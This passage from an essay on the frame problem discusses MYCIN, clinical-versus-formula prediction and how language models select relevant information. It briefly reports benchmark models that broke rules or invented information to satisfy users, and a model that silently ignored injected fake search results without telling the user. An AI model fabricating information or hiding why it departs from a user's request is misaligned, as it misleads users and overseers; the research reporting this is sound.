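I think these replies show that the regress does not make it impossible to select what is relevant, but they do not show that writing more lists would solve the problem. If the robot's cue picks the right list nine times out of ten, the robot will use the wrong list the tenth time, and nothing on that list will reveal the mistake. We could add a second cue to check the first, but the second can mislead the robot too.

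### Small worlds and missing concepts

Decision theorists face the same difficulty when they choose how much detail to put into a model. Savage called a simplified model a "small world", and his ideal was one that implicitly includes whatever it leaves out. Loui's rental car example shows how demanding this ideal is. For the smaller model to be as good as the larger one, Loui would have had to give the Alfa lower values from the start, reflecting the chairman's effect without including him in the model. Someone who had rented many Alfas at the department's expense might have learned such values from experience, but Loui had no reason to think his first values were too high until he remembered the chairman.

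Putting everything into the model is no more practical. With n yes-or-no properties there are 2ⁿ complete descriptions of the world, or 3ⁿ if descriptions may leave properties out. Ten properties give 1,024 complete descriptions, and thirty give more than a billion. Loui notes that decision theory avoids this burden by assuming that only a few properties are relevant. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, a standard work in the field, never explicitly considers an algebra larger than 2¹⁰. The assumption is harmless there because an author who invents a decision can also decide what matters to it, which an advisor cannot do for a client's real decision.

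Loui's method is to enlarge the model until time runs out, which may not be the best time to stop. Calculating the best time to stop would also take time, and we would need another calculation to decide how long to spend on the first. Loui concludes that at some level "one has to take one's chances". This is sensible advice for anyone with a deadline, though following it means accepting that some decisions will be wrong.

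Some considerations cannot enter a model because the person making the decision has no concept of them. Economists call this unawareness, and the usual models of knowledge have no room for it. Devereaux and Koppl (2024), in *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems*, describe how those models work. The theorist begins with a fixed set of propositions, and a state of the world is a consistent assignment of true or false to all of them. What people know then obeys a system of logic called S5, which includes the principle

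not K(p) → K(not K(p))

where K(p) means that the person knows that p. If you don't know something, in other words, you know that you don't know it. That is reasonable for someone who wonders whether it will rain tomorrow. It is wrong for someone who built a house with very thick stone walls in 1850. He did not know that the walls would one day block wireless signals, and he did not know that he didn't know it, because he had never heard of wireless.

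Devereaux and Koppl argue that innovation continually creates possibilities of this kind. They distinguish three levels of novelty, which a taxi company can illustrate. If the price of fuel rises, the company only has to change a number in its model. If the city introduces a charge for driving in the centre, the company has to add a variable. When phone apps allow anyone with a car to compete for its passengers, the company has to rethink what business it is in. Devereaux and Koppl conclude that in an economy that keeps producing changes of this last kind, people's beliefs never entirely match the truth.

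The conclusion depends on how much novelty there is. A taxi company can expect a good deal over thirty years, but hardly any when planning tomorrow's rota. The conclusion also applies to every kind of advisor. A general world model built in 1850 would not have contained wireless either, so it would have helped the man with the stone walls no more than a builder's checklist. Real novelty therefore supports step 2 but not step 4. Broad knowledge has an advantage only where somebody already knows the relevant fact and the list omits it.

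### Choosing the variables

Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, restates the problem for people who work with statistics. To predict an outcome Y, an analyst chooses some variables X and uses the law of total probability:

Pr(Y) = Σ Pr(Y | X = x) Pr(X = x)

The formula multiplies the chance of the outcome Y given each possible value x by the chance of x, then adds up the results. The analyst's frame is the choice of which variables to include. Fauriat calls this choice circular. To know which variables matter, the analyst needs some idea of what could affect Y, which the analysis was supposed to help supply.

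Fauriat concludes that an omitted variable does not widen the error bars, because "it does not appear at all". The usual checks don't reveal it either. Sensitivity analysis changes the values of variables already in the model, and averaging several models covers only the models someone thought to include. The article is a review with illustrative cases and does not measure how often this happens. Fauriat discloses that a language model generated its prose.

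The claim about error bars is too strong as a general rule. Suppose a firm sends out parcels every day, either by courier or in its own van. The van is late 15% of the time. The courier is late 4% of the time on ordinary days and 34% of the time when there is a strike, which happens one day in five. Its overall rate is

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.34 = 0.10

A program that doesn't represent strikes can still learn the 10% from past deliveries, so strikes do affect its forecast. But it will recommend the courier every day, even during a strike, when the van would be much better.

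Fauriat's description fits a different case, in which no strike occurred while the firm was collecting its records. The program would then expect the courier to be late 4% of the time, and the records would contain no sign of a problem. Fauriat illustrates this with a well-known story about a turkey that a farmer feeds every morning. The turkey grows more confident each day that he will feed it again, and is most confident on the morning before the holiday.

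The article's first example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. According to Fauriat, the engineering analysis gave too little prominence to how the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, would behave at temperatures outside the range of earlier data. But this example does not clearly support step 2. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned about the cold. The people in charge had heard of the danger and launched anyway, so a longer list of considerations might not have saved the shuttle.

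### Where to draw the boundary

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, developed the idea behind many of these replies, which he called bounded rationality. He argued that we should judge a decision by what is reasonable for someone with limited time and knowledge. Such a person can set a standard and stop searching as soon as something meets it, which Simon called satisficing. Someone looking for a flat might take the first one that has two bedrooms and costs less than 1,000 a month.

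Fodor replied that this does not explain how to draw the boundary between relevant and irrelevant information. The person looking for a flat has already decided that bedrooms and rent matter, and satisficing does not tell her whether to check for damp. A heuristic that limits a search to certain kinds of information also depends on someone's view of which kinds are relevant. Fodor complained that in AI programs "the programmer decides, case by case" what goes into the database, with no principle for leaving the rest out.

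Chow thinks that Fodor's arguments against heuristics are poor, but he agrees that heuristics leave part of the problem unsolved. Heuristics can keep a search short, but so could a useless rule, such as considering only the top three items on our grocery list whatever the decision. The unsolved part is explaining why people so often consider the right things.

Chow argues that simple search methods work for people because their knowledge is already well organised in memory. He compares this knowledge to a large bookcase. If the books are ordered by author, we can find *The Hound of the Baskervilles* quickly by looking under Doyle. If they are ordered by subject, we can look among the mysteries. If they are in no order, no method will do much better than luck. Chow admits that nobody really understands how memory becomes organised.

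Chow concludes that people do not solve the problem of knowing what is relevant, and that in everyday life they don't need to. But he makes an exception for high-stakes reasoning, such as science and philosophy, where we raise our standards and what comes to mind easily may no longer be good enough. Science needs teams of people working for a long time, and they still get things wrong. Chow does not discuss advice, but a decision about whether to have an operation or build a dam surely belongs with the exceptions. His defence of ordinary thinking therefore does not refute step 2 for the decisions that matter most to the argument.

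The bookcase also gives some support to step 4. A quick search can turn up an unexpected consideration only if the collection includes it and the shelving leads us to it. Even a good arrangement can separate relevant books. Chow points out that to understand Sherlock Holmes's methods we might also want a biography of Doyle and a book about real detectives, which could be on quite different shelves.

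Designers can partly answer Fodor without a theory of relevance. They can try several boundaries on what to consider in past cases, count the misses and false alarms from each, and keep the one that does the least harm. This lets them use evidence to help settle what was a question of principle, but only if future cases resemble the past ones.

### How often a list fails

The arguments above, especially isotropy, give good support to the claim that no list covers every possible decision. They do not show that unlisted considerations decide many of the cases advisors actually meet. That is an empirical question, and the examples cannot answer it. McCarthy invented his sea monster and Chow his football match. Some of the failures in Fauriat's article are real, but they were included because something went wrong, and we would also need to know how many models left things out without causing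 harm.

How often an incomplete list fails depends on how likely the missing considerations are to change the best option. As an invented example, suppose that the list for a certain kind of decision omits 1,000 rare considerations, all independent of one another. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the best option, at least one will do so in about 1% of decisions. If each has a 1 in 5,000 chance, at least one will do so in about 18% of decisions. Isotropy holds in both cases, but the list fails about 18 times as often in the second.

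In the second case, adding 100 of the 1,000 considerations to the list would lower the figure only from about 18% to 16.5%. A list works well when a few considerations decide most cases, but not when many rare ones each decide a few.

To find out which situation we are in, we would have to write the list first and then follow many decisions. People who knew each case well could judge afterwards whether anything missing from the list would have changed the best option. They would probably still undercount these omissions, because some are never noticed, as when a traveller crosses the river safely by boat and never finds out about the bridge.

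## Advisors that work from a fixed list of factors

Researchers have compared simple formulas with human experts since the 1920s and have built advisory programs that use fixed lists of factors since the 1970s. An advisor that uses a short list can do better than specialists on ordinary cases and still give disastrous advice in a case its designers did not provide for.

### What MYCIN could represent

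Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It was an expert system, a program meant to reproduce a specialist's skill in one field. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) uses MYCIN as its main example of how such programs lack common sense.

The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a 1978 session whose opening screen reads, "It is understood that you have a patient who may have an infection." The doctor had therefore already made the first judgement about relevance by deciding that the case suited an infection program. MYCIN then prompted the doctor for the patient's name, age and sex, the suspected organisms, the likely site of the infection, the symptoms and the laboratory results. The doctor answered in single words or standard phrases, so the program never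 had to interpret ordinary English. It then recommended a course of antibiotics and could explain its reasoning if the doctor wanted to check the recommendation.

MYCIN worked from rules, each with a pattern and an action. If the pattern matched the facts MYCIN had collected, it carried out the action. Otherwise, it tried another rule. In simplified form, a rule might have the pattern "the organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative and grows without oxygen" and the action "record Bacteroides as a likely cause".

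MYCIN's rules dealt with bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. McCarthy points out that they did not include doctors, hospitals, illness or death. MYCIN also could not compare two patients' infections, which would have made it hard to modify the program to learn from its cases.

MYCIN also did not predict the effects of the treatments it chose among. According to *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of McCarthy's lecture, the doctors who supplied MYCIN's knowledge had considered those effects, but the program contained only the resulting recommendations. A doctor could not ask it what might go wrong with penicillin, or when the patient would be ready to go home.

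MYCIN was very good within its scope. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) ran it on ten difficult meningitis cases. They gave the same case summaries to five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student, and added the treatment each patient had actually received to the comparison. Eight specialists from other institutions judged all the prescriptions without knowing that one prescriber was a program. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the faculty and 30% for the student. The best faculty member scored 62.5%, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN.

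MYCIN also never failed to cover a treatable organism, while the other prescribers failed seven times in total, five of them in a single case of tuberculous meningitis. Yu and colleagues quote a medical maxim that "one has to think of the disease to recognize it", and they note that the program will not omit a rare disease once someone has added it. This is an advantage because people often miss considerations they know well, and a list prevents that for everything on it.

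But the trial included only ten cases, all of meningitis, which MYCIN was designed to cover. It gave limited evidence of how well the program chose among the possibilities on its list, and it could not show how often a patient would need something that was not on the list.

McCarthy describes two ways MYCIN failed outside its scope. One involved the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, which researchers identified only after MYCIN was complete. When a doctor entered it, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response". This was unhelpful, but the doctor could at least see that the program had no advice to give.

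The other failure was harder to see because the recommendation looked like a good one. For a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss from the damaged intestines long before the two weeks were up. MYCIN missed this danger because it represented neither fluid loss nor death. McCarthy expected a doctor to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too, so the danger depends on the user's common sense.

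MYCIN never went into routine use. Some experts told McCarthy that it would be fit for sale if someone kept its knowledge up to date, while others thought it was nowhere near usable because it had no way to detect cases beyond its limits. Updates would have fixed the problem with Legionnaires' disease but not necessarily the one with cholera, because MYCIN already accepted the name of the cholera bacterium and had a treatment for it.

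Learning from experience would not have been enough either. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, McCarthy recalls Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned the best values for its numerical parameters. No setting of those parameters could produce some kinds of play, because they depended on recognising a strategic situation that the program could not represent. A version of MYCIN that learned in this way might have rated tetracycline lower for cholera, but it could not have learned to recommend replacing lost fluid.

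### Writing common sense down by hand

McCarthy thought that more rules of the same kind would not have given MYCIN what it lacked, because each such rule ties a fact to one procedure. For example, colliding objects often make a noise. We can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain one, or explain a silence, and to predict that the dog will bark if an intruder steps on the gravel. A program with rules like MYCIN's would need a separate rule for each use.

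In 1984, the year of McCarthy's lecture, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in a logical language, so that a program could use each fact for many purposes. Its staff entered facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that dead people stay dead. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. Over the next four decades, the project collected millions of statements and found some commercial and government users, but it never came close to an ordinary adult's common sense.

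Cyc's disappointing results suggest that people cannot easily produce a general world model by listing what they know. A single project can't prove this, and some of the difficulty may have been in getting the program to find the right facts among those it already had. The results don't show that an advisor can do without a general world model, because Cyc was an attempt to write one.

### Formulas against clinicians

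In psychology and medicine, advisors that use short lists of factors have often done better than experts, even though every list leaves so much out.

The psychologist Paul Meehl made this argument famous in a 1954 book that compared two ways of combining information about a person to predict what will happen. A clinician thinks it over and reaches a judgement, while a mechanical method applies a fixed procedure, such as a formula or table. Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl restricted his claim to questions with few possible answers and to machine-readable data. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

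The formulas can be very simple. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the sociologist Ernest Burgess's 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parole cases. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age, type of crime and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable for each prisoner. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

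In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students using personality and aptitude tests, an eight-page form about each student's life, and an interview. A formula that used only a college aptitude score and high school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

These results are typical. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl report that mechanical prediction was clearly better in 64 of these studies, clinicians were clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. "Clearly better" meant a lead roughly as large as being right 60% of the time instead of 50%. The 8 studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common.

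In most of these studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and no study gave the formula more information than the clinicians. On average, the clinicians still did no better than the formula. This is strong evidence that access to more considerations is not enough to make someone a better advisor.

The record of these formulas is weaker evidence about advice on whole decisions. Whether a prisoner will break parole is a yes-or-no question that somebody else has already chosen. Nobody used the formulas to judge whether there was a better option than parole. The formulas also depend on the future resembling the past. Recht notes that prediction rules quickly lose accuracy as populations change, yet medical risk scores may go decades without being updated.

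### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known example of what a formula can miss. In it, a table of past behaviour gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on any given Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The table still gives 90%, though anyone who knows about the leg would put the chance near zero.

Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such things, but replied that when a clinician says "this one is different", we should check how often that clinician has been right about this before. An invented example shows why this matters. Over 1,000 Fridays, Glotz goes to the cinema 900 times, and on 10 of the other Fridays he has a broken leg. The table, which always predicts that he will go, is right 900 times, while an observer who spots exactly the 10 broken legs is right 910 times.

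Suppose the observer also mistakenly thinks she sees a reason for Glotz to stay at home on 20 other Fridays. He goes to the cinema on about 18 of them, so she loses 18 correct predictions and gains 2. She finishes with 894, fewer than the table, although she noticed every broken leg.

Recht explains the formula's success by the way we keep score. Let x be the data about a case, and let q be the share of cases with that data in which the event happens. If we measure error by the square of the difference between prediction and outcome, a prediction p has an average error of

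q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is smallest when p = q. So if we judge predictions by averages, the best prediction for a case is the rate among all cases with the same data. For Glotz, whose only recorded data is that it is Friday, the best prediction is always 0.9.

The average error is then 0.09. On a Friday with a broken leg the error is 0.81, nine times as large, but only one Friday in a hundred is like this, so such Fridays add just 0.0081 to the average. A table's prediction can therefore be badly wrong when someone has a broken leg, even if its average error is low.

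Rare factors also add little to a list's coverage. Suppose that 10 common factors decide 90% of cases, and 1,000 rare ones decide the remaining 10%, or one case in 10,000 each. Adding 100 of the rare factors to a list of the 10 common ones makes it eleven times as long but raises its coverage only from 90% to 91%.

Now compare the original ten-factor list with a clinician who could in principle think of all 1,010 factors. Suppose the list gives the right answer whenever one of its own factors decides the case, and the wrong answer otherwise. The clinician weighs familiar evidence less consistently and gets 85% of the common cases right. She also notices the decisive fact in half of the rare ones. In 100 cases, her expected number of right answers is

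0.85 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 81.5

The list gets 90 right. It wins easily, although she catches five cases that it can never catch.

The result may change if some errors are worse than others. All 10 of the list's errors are in rare cases, while the clinician makes 13.5 errors in common cases and 5 in rare ones. If an error in a rare case does r times as much harm as one in a common case, the total harm is 10r for the list and 13.5 + 5r for the clinician, so she is the better advisor when r is above 2.7. The cholera patient's death is surely more than 2.7 times as bad as a second-best choice of antibiotic. Studies that count correct predictions do not measure r, so Meehl's result can hold for accuracy even if a list is a poor choice for decisions where the rare errors are the catastrophic ones.

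Grove and Meehl suggest improving a formula by adding the kinds of data that clinicians say helped them beat it. This should work well for common factors. But if a factor decides only one case in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that even 3,000 past records, as many as Burgess had, would contain no example of it. Someone would have to add such a factor from general knowledge.

General knowledge can also cover many rare factors at once. Anyone who knows that people tend to stay home when they can't walk comfortably can account for a sprained ankle or a recent operation as well as a broken leg, without a separate entry for each. This is the claimed advantage of a broad model in step 4 of the argument, though the advisor still has to avoid the observer's 20 false alarms.

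### Can a narrow advisor recognise its limits?

A fixed-scope advisor would be much safer if it could detect when a case was outside its scope and pass that case to someone else. MYCIN's reply to a new bacterium was a crude version of this. A more refined program could compare each patient with past cases and give a warning if a test result was far outside the usual range, or if a combination of ordinary results had never occurred. These checks can detect unusual values of the factors on the list.

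Advisors that work from a fixed list of factors cannot detect a fact that nobody enters. Recht's reasoning about predictions also applies to warnings. If two cases have identical data, a fixed rule must warn in both or in neither. The Friday with the broken leg has the same data as every other Friday, so a program that warned about it would also have to warn about the 99 ordinary Fridays.

The program could report its overall error rate, which would help people decide whether to use it. But a doctor who knows only that the program is wrong one time in ten cannot tell which patients it is wrong about.

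Cholera poses a different difficulty because the doctor did enter the important fact. The bacterium's name was a valid answer, but MYCIN lacked knowledge of what the disease does to a patient. Designers could add a special warning for cholera, but only after one of them thought of the problem.

The program could also end every consultation by asking whether anything else about the case is unusual. If the doctor types that the patient is losing fluid fast, the program needs broad knowledge to use the answer, just as it would with a vaguely worded list. It could instead refer every such answer to a specialist, but then the doctor must still think to mention the fact, and the specialist must deal with many harmless remarks.

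The comparisons with clinicians provide little evidence about whether clinicians or formulas are better at recognising cases they cannot judge. Grove and Meehl left out some comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict but the formula had to predict for everybody. That was fair, because the clinicians could otherwise have avoided the hardest cases. But when the stakes are high, knowing when to decline may be a large part of an advisor's value.

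Broad knowledge does not guarantee this ability either. In *CAR-bench*, Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026) tested in-car assistants built on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text. Each assistant talks to a simulated user and has 58 software tools for jobs such as navigation, charging and controlling the vehicle. *TRACE* (2026), which uses the same test, explains that some tasks remove a tool, a setting or a result that the assistant needs. For example, a driver might ask it to open the sunroof when it has no sunroof control, and it should admit that it can't. Other tasks contain ambiguous requests, which the assistant should resolve by looking up information where possible and asking the user only where necessary.

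CAR-bench has 254 public tasks, and according to *Policy as Code* (2026), an assistant gets credit on the main measure only if it passes a task in all three independent trials. The CAR-bench website reports that the best model did this on 80% of ordinary tasks, 60% of tasks with something missing and 46% of ambiguous tasks. It passed 70% of the ambiguous tasks at least once, so there were about a quarter that it passed in some trials but not all.

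The 60% figure means that the model failed at least one of three trials on 40% of these tasks, not necessarily that it hallucinated "40% of the time", as the website says. It could have failed anywhere from about 13% of individual trials, if it failed only once on each of those tasks, to 40%, if it failed every time. Kirmayr and colleagues found that even the strongest models often acted too early on ambiguous requests. When something was missing, they frequently broke the rules or made up information to satisfy the user.

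These baselines date from January 2026, and newer models may do better. But the test is easier than the broken leg case in one respect, because the assistant has access to its list of tools and their results, which contain evidence of the gap. MYCIN contained far less knowledge than any of these models, but it was more dependable in this narrow respect, since it rejected a bacterium that was not on its list instead of making up a treatment.

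## How language models select what is relevant

Developers train a large language model on trillions of words to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training gradually adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the predictions are good. Nobody gives the model a list of considerations or rules about relevance. Everything it later uses to answer a question comes from the prompt, which is the text it is given, or from the weights.

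### Attention, step by step

Most current language models are transformers. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes attention as the transformer's central innovation. Attention adjusts how the network represents each token based on the tokens around it, giving more weight to the more relevant ones.

The network represents a token as a vector, a list of numbers. At each layer it multiplies this vector by three matrices of learned weights, which gives a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the network compares that token's query with the key of every token up to that point. A close match gives the matching token a large weight, and the network then adds up all the values in proportion to their weights. For the whole prompt at once, the formula is

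Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values. QKᵀ contains a score for each query-key pair, calculated by summing the products of their matching entries. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing with d. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total for its row, so each token's weights add up to 1.

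In the phrase "muddy river bank", the word "bank" is ambiguous until the network uses the neighbouring words. In an example with invented vectors of only two numbers, the query for "bank" might be (1, 2).

| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| muddy | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.09 | (0, 2) |
| river | (0, 2) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.73 | (0, 10) |
| bank | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.18 | (5, 5) |

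Let the first number in each value stand for money and the second for water, although real vectors are rarely so tidy. The weighted sum is

0.09 × (0, 2) + 0.73 × (0, 10) + 0.18 × (5, 5) ≈ (0.9, 8.4)

The network uses this sum to update its vector for "bank", which is now mostly about water. If we replace "river" with "savings", with the same key but the value (10, 0), the sum is roughly (8.2, 1.1), and the updated vector is mostly about money.

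The matrices give "river" a high score because that helped to predict text during training, not because a programmer wrote a rule that rivers are relevant to banks. A layer has many attention heads, each with its own matrices, so one head can track which noun a pronoun refers to while another matches verbs to their subjects.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreyfus objected that the robots of the 1990s responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and not to context. Transformers partly meet this objection, because what a word contributes depends on the words before it, and the network doesn't first have to choose the right list of what is relevant to the situation.

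Attention is similar to R2D1 because it computes a score between each token and itself, and between that token and every earlier one, however irrelevant. A prompt of 1,000 tokens requires 500,500 scores for each head in each layer. Computers can manage this because each score takes little arithmetic, many can run in parallel, and the prompt is finite.

Irrelevant tokens never get an attention weight of exactly zero. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 5 after scaling and all the others have 0. Its weight is about 60% among 100 other tokens, but only 1.5% among 10,000. Training can widen the gap between the scores, but an important sentence still gets lost more easily in a long prompt.

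### What the prompt leaves out

Attention can only move information between tokens already in the context. If a road authority describes its bridge and its riverside detour but doesn't mention floods, the model has to get its knowledge about floods from its weights. An advisor that couldn't do this could only rank what the client had already mentioned.

Much of a model's factual knowledge seems to be stored in its feed-forward layers, which alternate with the attention layers and process each token's vector separately. Roughly, each feed-forward layer holds many learned patterns with associated content. When a vector matches a pattern, the layer adds that pattern's content to the vector. For example, attention might combine "detour", "beside the river" and "only other route" from the prompt in one vector, which might then match a pattern that adds information about flooding from the model's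 weights.

On a small scale, researchers can watch a language model select what is relevant. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied several of Anthropic's Claude models with a tool that shows which words a model is disposed to say at each stage of its processing. They gave a model the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the predicted new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

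The model therefore recalled an unstated fact and reasoned with it. But that question describes a spider, so anyone who answers it has to think of one. A request for the cheapest way to close a bridge doesn't describe a flood, and a model can give a fluent answer that doesn't account for one.

### Does learned relevance answer Fodor?

Fodor doubted that any feasible computation could draw on everything a mind knows. Language models look like a counterexample, since the same network can connect bridges with rivers, hospitals and budgets. Cyc's staff had to think of a fact before they could enter it, but a language model can learn a connection from text that reflects it even indirectly, such as reports of floods that cut off a detour.

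Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test the claim directly. Each of 13 models played a city guide whose client wanted to go to the library. The prompt listed ten facts, including a broken-down car, delayed trains, an apartment block that could collapse at any moment, and mimosa in bloom. The model had to say which facts affected the route and which it could ignore. It then had to revise the route after a path closed and the client asked to go on to a museum by train. Several commercial models scored consistently well over five trials, and Oka suggests that they may be acquiring the abilities the frame problem demands.

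This is weak evidence, because the prompt supplies the ten facts and the model only has to sort them. R2D1 could have sorted ten implications before the bomb went off. The prompt also includes no map, so nobody can tell whether the unstable building is near the route.

Sceptics say that a model learns which things people usually mention together, and that this only approximates relevance. For example, someone planning a walking holiday in Patagonia in July needs winter clothes, although most writing about July holidays is about summer. Current models probably get this right, because plenty of text describes Patagonia's seasons. The approximation is more likely to fail where the usual association is strong and few texts correct it.

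Millière and Buckner describe a more careful version of this view, on which models succeed by interpolation: they do well on cases similar enough to their training examples and poorly outside that range. In support, sceptics point out that a superficial change in wording can make a model fail a task it had seemed to master. Millière and Buckner call the cruder claim that models only predict tokens a "redescription fallacy", because it confuses the goal of training with a full description of what the trained system does. Models also write text that appears nowhere in their training data, so they are not just repeating it.

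For advice, much depends on what counts as similar. Nobody has written about this authority's bridge with this detour and this hospital, but a model that can recombine familiar parts might not need to have seen the combination. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence of such recombining. When they replaced the internal representation of France with that of China in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, the model gave China's instead. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer only 76 times, or 101 times when they doubled its strength.

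The sceptics have another argument, which applies even to a model that recombines well. Training rewards a model for predicting what people write, but people may leave out things that matter to a decision because they overlook them or find them too obvious to mention. Later training, in which people rank the model's answers, may not correct this, because a rater who has never thought about floods could mark down a flood warning as a digression. On the other hand, people write a great deal after things go wrong, and an inquiry into a flooded detour may record exactly what the planners missed.

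*Machines of Meaning* (2024) raises a different problem, which it calls the "prediction frame problem". It argues that models remain limited to their training data and cannot learn incrementally as language changes. A model's weights do stay fixed between rounds of training, but a model can use new facts in its prompt, and many models can now search the web. The Stanford entry's point about bananas and mandolins also applies to search, because fast lookup doesn't explain how a system knows what to look up. For example, a model will search for a flood map only if it has already identified flooding as possibly relevant.

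Unlike a search engine, a language model has a mechanism for choosing what to look up. It computes queries from the context, and training has arranged its knowledge so that these queries often retrieve something useful. In terms of Chow's bookcase, the books are in a good order but there is no catalogue. We can follow every multiplication in the computation and still not know why the learned queries find the right things, or when they will fail.

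Language models are therefore strong evidence against Fodor's claim that the task is infeasible, but they do not provide the general account of relevance he wanted. Sperber and Wilson similarly conceded that their own theory does not solve the frame problem as Fodor defined it. A client does not need a general theory of relevance, as long as there is some other way to find out how often the advisor misses something relevant.

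### A workspace for competing specialists

Two decades before these models, Shanahan and Baars argued in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (2005) that Fodor had confused a large store of knowledge with an unmanageable one. A computer can find an item among a billion sorted items in about 30 comparisons. They also called the design of Dennett's robot "absurd" because the robot works through implications one at a time.

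Their alternative comes from Baars's theory of consciousness. Many specialised processes run in parallel, each detecting a particular kind of information, and compete for access to a shared workspace. The winner's information goes out to all the others, which react to it, and the competition starts again. This produces a single train of thought that can draw on any of these processes.

Shanahan and Baars give the example of a person who sees an elephant in an inkblot. On the view they attribute to Fodor, a central process checks for a face, then a butterfly, and so on until it reaches elephants. They propose instead that a specialized process constantly checks for elephants and responds at once. No central process has to determine what is relevant, because each specialized process can rate its own relevance and the one with the highest rating wins.

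This explains how a brain could avoid a long search, but each specialist still has to detect when it has something relevant to contribute. That is easy for an elephant detector shown an elephant-shaped blot, but harder for a specialist in rivers, which has to detect that its knowledge is relevant to a request about closing a bridge.

The ratings also have to be accurate. Suppose there are 1,000 specialists, only the river specialist is useful, and each of the others wrongly bids 1% of the time. About ten false bids then compete with the real one. If all the bids are equally strong, the river specialist wins only about one time in ten.

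Shanahan and Baars discuss a harder case, in which a conclusion matters although none of the beliefs behind it look relevant. They set it aside because people miss such conclusions too. McDermott replies similarly, but neither reply does much to help someone who wants advice.

Gurnee and colleagues reported in July 2026 that language models have something like a workspace. For each word in a model's vocabulary, their tool finds a direction in the model's internal vectors that, on average across 1,000 texts, makes the word more likely to appear now or later. Usually about 25 of these directions are active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. When a model reads a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words are present in the workspace at any time.

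The task affects what enters this small workspace. When a model continued a passage, it broke its lines at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the workspace. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how many characters a line had. In another test, they gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, but when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez.

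Suppressing the workspace barely affected the model's performance on multiple-choice tests and sentiment judgements, but severely impaired it on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step. Performance on arithmetic problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the written steps partly replaced the workspace.

These results show that a model has a limited space for deliberate reasoning and that the question helps to determine what enters it, but not that the right things enter. In the reasoning tests, as with the spider, the researchers already knew which intermediate idea the answer needed. They also do not claim to have found separate specialists competing for entry, the part of Shanahan and Baars's proposal meant to deal with relevance. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discussed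 the finding because of its possible bearing on consciousness, but a conscious advisor could still overlook a flood.

The tool could still help explain why a model leaves something out. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, and words such as "fake" and "injection" appeared in its workspace. It ignored the results but did not tell the user why. If an advisor fails to mention a flood, reading its workspace might show whether the idea of a flood was absent or was present but left out of the advice. The two failures would need different remedies, but someone would first have to think of looking for "flood".

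### Finding what matters in a large collection

The relevant facts are often written down, but in more documents than a model can read at once. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method for this problem. The method starts from a theory in cognitive science that relevance depends on the task and changes as we learn more.

Their running example is the question of how many people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. Bram Stoker's novel consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings by people who mostly don't understand what they are seeing. A newspaper reports an unidentified corpse tied to the helm of a ship. We learn little about Dracula from this report alone, but the captain writes in his last log entry that he will tie his hands to the wheel, which suggests that the corpse is his.

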